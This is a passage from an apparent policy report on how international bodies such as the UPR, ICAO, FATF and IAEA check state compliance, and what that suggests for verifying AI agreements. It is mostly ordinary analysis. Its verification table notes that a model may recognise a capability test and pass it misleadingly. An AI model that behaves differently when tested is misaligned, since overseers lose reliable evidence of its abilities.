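States accept roughly three-quarters of the recommendations they receive. UPR Info, a non-profit that tracks the process, found that midway between the first and second reviews, governments had fully or partly carried out 48% of the recommendations, including nearly a fifth of those they had not accepted. Acceptance is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to whether a government will carry out a recommendation.

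The 48% figure counts partial steps and relies on reports from governments, campaigners and UN bodies. It doesn't measure the review's effect, since some governments would have acted anyway. Easy recommendations also raise the figure. The political scientist Edward McMahon sorted recommendations by how much action they called for, and found that states accept requests to continue existing work far more readily than requests for a specific change. A government that accepts 90% of its recommendations may therefore have lenient reviewers rather than a good record. Compliance scores for G7 and G20 promises have the same problem.

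### Climate: many governments file late

Under the Paris Agreement, each party should submit an inventory of its emissions, an account of progress towards its target, and information on financial and other support every two years. Independent experts check the report, and other governments can then question the party in an open session.

The first of these transparency reports were due on 31 December 2024. Roughly 85 of the 195 parties (about 44%) filed on time, and the total passed 100 during 2025. The 44% figure understates compliance, because the least developed countries and small island states, about 75 parties, may file when they choose. Probably a little over half of the parties with a firm deadline met it. A compliance committee can ask a late government for an explanation and suggest help, but cannot penalise it.

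Some of the delay comes from a lack of capacity, since an emissions inventory needs statistics on energy, farming and forests that many governments don't have. This is less of a problem under the ozone treaty, partly because its fund pays for national ozone offices. Reports on AI policy are easier to write than an emissions inventory, but a small ministry may still struggle if UNESCO, the UN Development Programme and the OECD each ask it for different information. The second climate reports are due at the end of December 2026. The United States doesn't have to submit one because it left the agreement in January.

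### When pressure from other governments works

The systems differ in who asks the questions and who words the findings.

| System | Who examines the government | Country visit | Who words the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO reports on AI ethics | Nobody | No | The government |
| UNESCO readiness assessments | Consultants and UNESCO staff | Local team | The same team, with the government |
| OECD bribery reviews | Two other parties and OECD staff | Yes | The Group, without a veto for the country |
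| Universal Periodic Review | Any UN member | No | Each state that makes a recommendation |
| Paris transparency reports | Experts, then other parties | Sometimes | The experts |

Valentina Carraro, Thomas Conzelmann and Hortense Jongen (2019) compared five peer reviews in *Fears of peers?* to find out why some put much more pressure on governments than others. They used a survey and interviews with participants. The best explanations were the design of the procedure and whether participants accepted pressure as a proper part of it. Neither the policy field nor the organisation in charge explained the differences. The study tested how much pressure participants perceived, not whether governments changed their policies.

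A forum can control publicity more easily than any other part of a review's design. The OECD publishes its bribery reports in full, so journalists and opposition politicians can use them. Under the UN's anti-corruption convention, a government must publish an executive summary but can keep the full report to itself.

Carraro and her colleagues found that participants' expertise did not explain how much pressure a review produced. Carraro separately compared the Universal Periodic Review, which is led by states, with the UN's committees of human rights experts. Participants saw the committees as less politicised but the state-led review as better at applying pressure. A government may care more about embarrassment in front of other governments than about an expert's criticism, even if the criticism is correct. But experts are more likely to spot a misleading answer, which matters a great deal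 in a field as technical as AI.

Repeated rounds and a frank secretariat probably help too, though the evidence for this comes more from single cases. Britain could ignore the first criticism of its bribery law more easily than the third. OECD staff stay in their posts while delegates change, so they remember what a government promised last time. They can also write a blunt first draft that no single delegation has to defend. In the Universal Periodic Review, by contrast, each criticism carries the name of the state that made it, which gives diplomats a reason to hold back.

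### Do states go easy on their allies?

In *The relational politics of shaming*, Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten (2018) studied recommendations from the Universal Periodic Review and found that states reviewed their strategic partners more leniently. But governments accepted criticism from partners more often than criticism from other states, even when the content was similar.

These two effects can offset each other. Suppose a rival makes ten demanding recommendations and the government accepts 20% of them, while an ally makes only four and the government accepts half. Each gets two accepted. The ally's silence on the other six still matters, particularly if they concern the worst abuses, and acceptance is only a promise to act. Favouritism therefore weakens reviews by friendly governments but doesn't make them worthless.

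The bribery reviews suggest that the procedure can limit favouritism. The Working Group criticised Britain in public even though most of its members were British allies. OECD staff had helped to draft the text, the members issued it as a group, and Britain could not block it. The members also had a commercial reason to be strict, because British companies that paid bribes might take contracts from their own companies. Governments that make their own AI developers pay for safety testing would have a similar reason to ask whether other countries do the same.

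### What a first AI peer review could examine

A review of AI policy would do best to start with things that examiners can check, such as incident reporting. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Its assessment relied on public sources. Visiting examiners could learn more by sending a test alert to the national contact point at night and asking officials to show what they did with the last real one.

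Governments could also raise AI in existing reviews. Any UN member can use the Universal Periodic Review to ask another about facial recognition or automated welfare decisions, without a new mandate. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups want the second UN Dialogue to ensure that the UN's human rights office and related bodies have enough resources to monitor harm from AI. These bodies currently have few people who could judge a government's answers on a technical subject.

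For frontier models, the choice of forum is harder. The OECD has the staff and the habit of frank review, but China is not a member, although the United States is. China belongs to UNESCO, but the United States is about to leave. UNESCO officials are also still trying to get members to apply its Recommendation on AI ethics. Putting the principles into practice was one of the main subjects at its AI ethics forum in Riyadh in September 2026, almost five years after the Recommendation, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). The Universal Periodic Review formally covers both countries, but the American absence in 2025 showed that a government can skip it and face only some criticism.

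## Audits, public lists and penalties

In aviation and finance, unlike in peer review, a country that gets a bad assessment can be denied new air routes or lose foreign investment. The international bodies that make the assessments have almost no power to impose penalties themselves. Instead, American regulators restrict the country's airlines, and banks do less business with countries on a public list. Nuclear inspectors can go further and have a state reported to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions.

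### Aviation standards and notified differences

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency for air transport. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, its Council of 36 states adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless most of the 193 members object.

ICAO's 2013 paper *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* distinguishes standards, which are necessary for safe or regular flights, from recommended practices, which are only desirable. A state that cannot or chooses not to comply with a standard must notify ICAO immediately, or within 60 days if the standard has been amended. For example, the standard for most airline runways requires a safety area of at least 90 metres beyond each end. An island airport with only 60 metres can stay open, but its government must tell ICAO. The government must also publish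 any significant difference in the national guide for pilots, so that foreign airlines know before they land.

Many states neglected this duty to notify differences, although it requires little work. ICAO called the situation "far from satisfactory". Most of the states that failed to notify had no procedure for identifying differences, and amendments came faster than small authorities could study them. ICAO was also slow to publish the differences that states reported, taking 22 months on average in some cases. A state with no notified differences might therefore have been following every standard, or it might never have checked whether it was.

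### How ICAO scores a state

ICAO began its present audit programme in 1999, after a rise in accidents. The auditors assess the government's oversight of aviation, not individual airlines. They work through a list of questions on eight areas, from legislation to accident investigation, and mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, gives the formula:

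Score (%) = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

The list had 790 questions in that period, but a country that builds no aircraft can skip those on aircraft design. If 700 questions apply to a country and 480 of its answers are satisfactory, it scores 480 ÷ 700, or 68.6%. An unsatisfactory answer becomes satisfactory only after the country fixes every problem the auditors found under that question and ICAO verifies the evidence.

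The average score of the 159 states in the comparison rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. ICAO put the world average at 69% for 2025. States scored higher on writing rules than on enforcing them. In 2024 they averaged 78% on basic aviation law, 63% on continuing inspections and 57% on resolving the safety problems they had found.

A single percentage can hide a dangerous gap, because a missing form and a missing inspector may each count as one failed question. ICAO therefore separately scores the questions that matter most for operational safety, and can also declare a "significant safety concern". Anyone can compare states' scores on ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page, which cautions that such a concern does not necessarily mean that a particular airline or aircraft is unsafe.

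The audit scores are good evidence that auditors find real weaknesses, but it is less clear how much the audits improve safety. Between 2014 and 2024, 50 repeat audits gave a higher score than the previous one, by 20.8 points on average, and 39 (44%) gave a lower score, by 15.3 points. ICAO treats the net gain of about 4.9 points per audit as a sign that the programme works. But it chooses whom to audit partly by risk and by reported progress, so the repeat audits aren't a random sample. It has also audited 187 of its 193 members at least once, which leaves almost no unaudited members for comparison.

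### The American penalty

ICAO does not ground a country's airlines when the country scores badly. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run its own assessments of countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or carry an American airline's flight code. It checks whether each country's aviation authority meets ICAO's standards, "not FAA regulations" (FAA, quoted in The Tico Times, *Costa Rica does not comply with International Civil Aviation Organization safety standards*, 2019). Two-thirds of the authorities in the first assessments were deficient.

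The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), a notice proposing changes to the policy, describes how the FAA restricts a country's airlines after an assessment finds problems. The assessors brief the country's aviation authority, give it their findings in writing and hold a final discussion at least 15 days later. If the authority still hasn't corrected the problems, the country drops from Category 1 to Category 2. Its airlines can keep their existing services to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't put their codes on those airlines' flights. The FAA writes the limits into each foreign airline's operating terms, using a template in its *N 8900.734* (2025).

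Costa Rica had been in Category 1 since 1996. The FAA reassessed it in October 2018, discussed the results with Costa Rican officials in February 2019, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and downgraded it that May. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists Costa Rica as back in Category 1 by April 2025, with Bangladesh and a group of Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2. India lost its Category 1 rating in January 2014 and regained it in April 2015, after the government recruited more full-time inspectors. The sequence suggests that the penalty worked, because India's growing airline industry had a lot to lose.

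However, the penalty has no effect on a country whose airlines have no American business, and it affects careful and careless airlines alike, although the failure is the regulator's. It also depends on one large market that other countries want to enter and that can do without some of them.

### How a country gets onto the money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, has even less formal power than ICAO because it is not based on a treaty. It has about 40 members, and regional partner bodies extend its reviews to a network of more than 200 jurisdictions and observers, according to FATF (2026).

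Evaluators from other governments first grade each country from "compliant" to "non-compliant" on 40 recommendations, such as identifying bank customers and recording who really owns a company. These grades mostly reflect the country's laws. The evaluators then grade the country's effectiveness from "high" to "low" on 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict launderers and courts confiscate their money.

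In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But nearly all had only low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other businesses applied the rules. The FATF's new round of evaluations places "greater emphasis on countries' results" (FATF, 2025). Aviation has a similar gap between legislation and enforcement.

A country normally reaches the grey list, officially the list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, in these steps:

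1. Its evaluation goes badly. In the previous round, one trigger was a failing grade on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations.
2. The country usually gets a year to improve.
3. If it makes too little progress, its government agrees an action plan with deadlines.
4. The FATF's members, who decide by consensus, add the country to the list.
5. The government reports on its progress, and assessors visit once it has substantially finished the plan.
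6. The members remove the country at one of their three meetings a year.

Monaco is a recent example. A regional body published a critical evaluation of it in January 2023, and it joined the grey list in June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). Two years later, its reforms had preliminary approval but still needed an on-site check (Tanti, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, 2026). Monaco came off the list on 30 October 2026, after 28 months.

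Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo left the list on the same day in October. The list had 22 countries in February, according to Comsure's *FATF Grey List Update* (2026). Two countries joined and two left in June, so the four October removals reduced the total to 18. Ghosh and Strohecker's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026) reports that Vietnam stayed on the list, with a warning about slow reform.

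The FATF also has a much shorter black list. It asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to make sure that financial firms carry out extra checks on business with Myanmar.

### How banks enforce the list

Being on the grey list mainly means that a country has promised to reform, and the FATF does not ask banks to cut it off. Some banks do so anyway. A bank that misses a launderer risks a large fine, while losing a few customers in a small economy costs it little. It may therefore demand more paperwork, charge more or close accounts.

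National law can add to the pressure. Britain used to require banks and other regulated firms to make extra checks on customers in countries on either list. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that since 30 June 2026 this automatic duty has applied only to the black list, although firms must still make extra checks wherever they judge the risk high. A country that gives the list binding force can withdraw it without the FATF's approval.

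In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that banks use the FATF's lists to judge risk, and that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing sooner than comparable countries that were not listed. This "market enforcement" works only if banks trust the assessor and the listed country needs foreign money. North Korea, which has little access to banks abroad, has been on the black list for over a decade.

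*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, gives the best-known estimate of the cost of grey-listing. It uses machine learning to compare capital flows in 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and estimates that grey-listing reduced inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, or $3.8 billion for an economy of $50 billion.

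That is a very large effect for a list with no formal sanctions, and the direction of Kida and Paetzold's result is more believable than its exact size. A government that neglects money laundering may also have weak courts or an unstable currency, which would deter investors even without the listing. The method tries to account for such differences but can only use those that appear in the data. An earlier study by Robert Kudrle, *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (2009), found no consistent effect of older blacklists on banking flows.

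The lists have high uptake and speed up changes in the law, but it is doubtful that they reduce money laundering. Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that the whole anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. The figure is rough because nobody can measure criminal money precisely, but the true share would have to be a hundred times higher for the policy to look successful.

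#### Harm and bias

Banks cannot easily tell money launderers from charities or migrants' families, so they sometimes stop serving all three. In 2013 Barclays, citing money-laundering risks, moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, a company that many Somalis relied on for money from relatives abroad. Some governments have also used the FATF's rules on terrorist financing as an excuse to restrict charities that criticise them. In 2021 the FATF began a project on these side effects.

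Critics also complain that the lists mostly contain poor or small countries. The grey list has never included a G7 member, although evaluators in 2016 rated the United States non-compliant on company ownership. Congress then required companies to report their owners, and the rating improved. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting, a reversal that would give a small country reason to fear being listed.

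The FATF has partly responded by giving priority, since October 2024, to scrutinising its own members, high-income countries and those with large financial sectors, and it has usually spared the least developed countries. Monaco, Turkey and Iceland have all been listed, so money or membership doesn't guarantee protection. But members decide by consensus, and it is hard to imagine the United States agreeing to its own listing, or foreign banks cutting themselves off from the dollar if it did.

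### Nuclear safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members without nuclear weapons to declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors then check the declarations using measurements, cameras, seals and dust samples.

The method is mainly bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 97 kg, 8 kg is missing, which is roughly what the IAEA assumes a state would need for one bomb. But at a plant that handles eight tonnes a year, 8 kg is only 0.1% of the total and can fall within the measurement error, so inspectors there have to rely more on cameras and seals.

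If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's 35-member Board can report it to the Security Council. The Council can then impose binding sanctions, as it did on North Korea and Iran, unless a permanent member vetoes them. When the Board reported Syria in 2011 over a suspected secret reactor, the Council took no action.

Several states have exposed other limits:

- **Iraq** ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. Its discovery after the 1991 Gulf War led the IAEA to create the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. States can choose whether to accept it.
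- **North Korea** made a false declaration in 1992. The inspectors' samples revealed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.
- **Iran** suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025, and inspectors could no longer confirm where its highly enriched uranium was.

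Inspections worked in the North Korean case, but enforcement failed. A state that wants a weapon badly enough can accept the sanctions or leave the treaty on three months' notice. Safeguards are still useful because the risk of discovery makes a secret programme slower and more expensive, and most states have little wish to start one. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built and let inspectors check its records in the 1990s.

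The five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accept only voluntary inspections, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Inspections are therefore most thorough in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to start with the countries that have the most advanced AI.

### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes applying the aviation and money-laundering models to AI. A new international organisation would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and certify countries whose governments enforce those standards, instead of certifying companies or models. Member states would refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if AI was used in the goods or their supply chains, and would not export chips and other specialised inputs to those countries.

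Certifying governments would let the international staff be small, since national regulators would do the daily supervision. No developer would have to show its secrets to a foreign official, and a government could adapt the rules to its own legal system.

The weakness of such an audit is that the inspector would judge the regulator and not the product. American aviation regulators are among the most experienced in the world, but they approved the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. AI regulators are much newer, and the records of ICAO and the FATF suggest that most governments would pass a law long before they could enforce it. A certificate would therefore need to depend on cases handled and faults corrected, with a separate result for the few most important questions.

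The import ban would also be much harder to apply now than it looked in 2023. So much ordinary software contains AI-written code that a customs officer could not tell which car or washing machine depended on an uncertified model, and downloadable models do not pass through customs. The chip ban is more workable because advanced chips are physical, expensive and made by very few firms.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which proposes the chip import certificate described earlier, compares this concentration with the supply of nuclear goods. Each nuclear good under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but many steps in AI chip production depend on one to three companies. The proposal would begin with a register that gives each advanced chip its own number, then add records of who holds it and random audits. It assumes that the most capable models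 will keep needing enormous clusters of chips. Controlling chips would achieve far less if developers found much more efficient methods or could train a model across many scattered sites.

### What inspectors could check in data centres and software

Researchers have since studied how one government could verify that another is keeping an AI agreement. Akash Wasil and colleagues (2024) compare ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Some need no permission, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and tips from whistleblowers. Others need inspectors inside data centres and chip factories, or chips that report their own location and use. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent approaches that use security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and people. They conclude that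 states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that some of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined attempts to cheat.

| Claim to verify | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A country has declared its large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales records | Small sites and smuggled chips |
| A data centre is not training an undeclared model | Usage records, random checks of chips, monitoring devices | Unproven equipment, and the risk of exposing secrets |
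| The model in use is the one that passed a test | A digital fingerprint of the model, repeated test questions | Frequent updates, and models used only inside the company |
| A model lacks a dangerous ability | Tests by outsiders | The model may recognise the test, or users may improve it later |
| A regulator enforces its rules | Case files, interviews, unannounced exercises | Officials can prepare a good file without doing much supervision |

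Random checks can work with quite small samples. If a data centre has secretly diverted 2% of its chips and inspectors check 200 chosen at random, the chance that they miss every diverted chip is 0.98²⁰⁰, about 1.8%. But random checks don't help if inspectors don't know that a site exists, which was the problem in Iraq.

An auditor can carry out such a check by sending a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips, a method that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* takes from work by Yonadav Shavit. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared job. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is calculating. This kind of design matters because a government will not let a rival's inspectors into its best laboratories if they might leave with the model. Hatz cites research by Ding that found a similar problem in nuclear safety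 cooperation, where countries can share simple safety devices fairly easily, but sharing complex ones requires close technical work and a lot of trust because each side may reveal something sensitive.

Software is harder to verify than hardware. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run a weather forecast. Once a model exists, someone can copy it onto a few disks, and no air sample or satellite will reveal the copy. So inspectors have their best opportunity before and during a large training run, when the project needs a building full of chips and a lot of electricity. The most realistic early agreements would cover a small number of very large sites.

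Interest in verification grew in 2026. Amodei's September proposal to the Security Council included verification, but Xinhua's account of the speech mentions no inspectors or penalties. American developers have promised to hire auditors, but China has no reason to trust auditors whom an American company has chosen and paid.

### Who would supply the penalty?

The penalty in the aviation system is restricted access to the American market, and the penalty behind the FATF's lists is restricted access to international banks. In AI, the United States and China together have about 90% of leading computing power, so they would be the main sources of any penalty as well as the main countries to inspect.

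Certification would put the most pressure on countries that import their chips, and a medium-sized one might improve its regulator as quickly as India did. But an agreement that disciplined these countries and not the two leading ones would deserve the same criticism as the FATF, and would be harder to justify.

Other governments could in theory press the United States. A Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the chips and memory that American developers use. But these governments rely on the United States for their defence, and cutting off sales would ruin some of their own best companies. The European Union has more usable penalties under the AI Act, which lets it fine a developer or restrict its models. These would make a company think carefully about its European customers, but they probably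 wouldn't make the US government accept inspectors.

China is also difficult to threaten because the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to it, for reasons unrelated to enforcing an AI agreement. A government cannot deter another with a penalty it will impose anyway, although the United States could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a team co-led from Beijing, argues that export controls come from a "zero-sum game mindset" that makes countries less willing to cooperate. It calls for a system centred on the UN. The natural enforcer in such a system would be the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action against themselves.

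A state may reject an international agency if it thinks a rival controls the penalties. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have owned the raw materials for nuclear weapons and run all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China would probably take the same view of an AI agency that could cut off chips only from America's rivals.

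That leaves penalties the two powers can impose on each other. Hatz describes an extreme version that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which each power would threaten to sabotage the other's AI infrastructure to deter it from racing to superintelligence. This needs no agreement or inspectorate, but a government could start a war by mistaking an ordinary data centre for a forbidden project.

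A milder option is for each side to stop complying if the other cheats. Neither needs a vote to do this, and a government that has delayed its own training runs can restart them within days. The threat works only if each government can detect cheating before the other gains a lasting lead. The IAEA faces the same problem and aims to detect the loss of bomb-ready material within about a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon within weeks. If a forbidden training run takes three months and monitoring equipment reveals it in the first week, the other government has most of that time to protest and then respond. With one inspection a year, the run could be over before the inspectors arrived.
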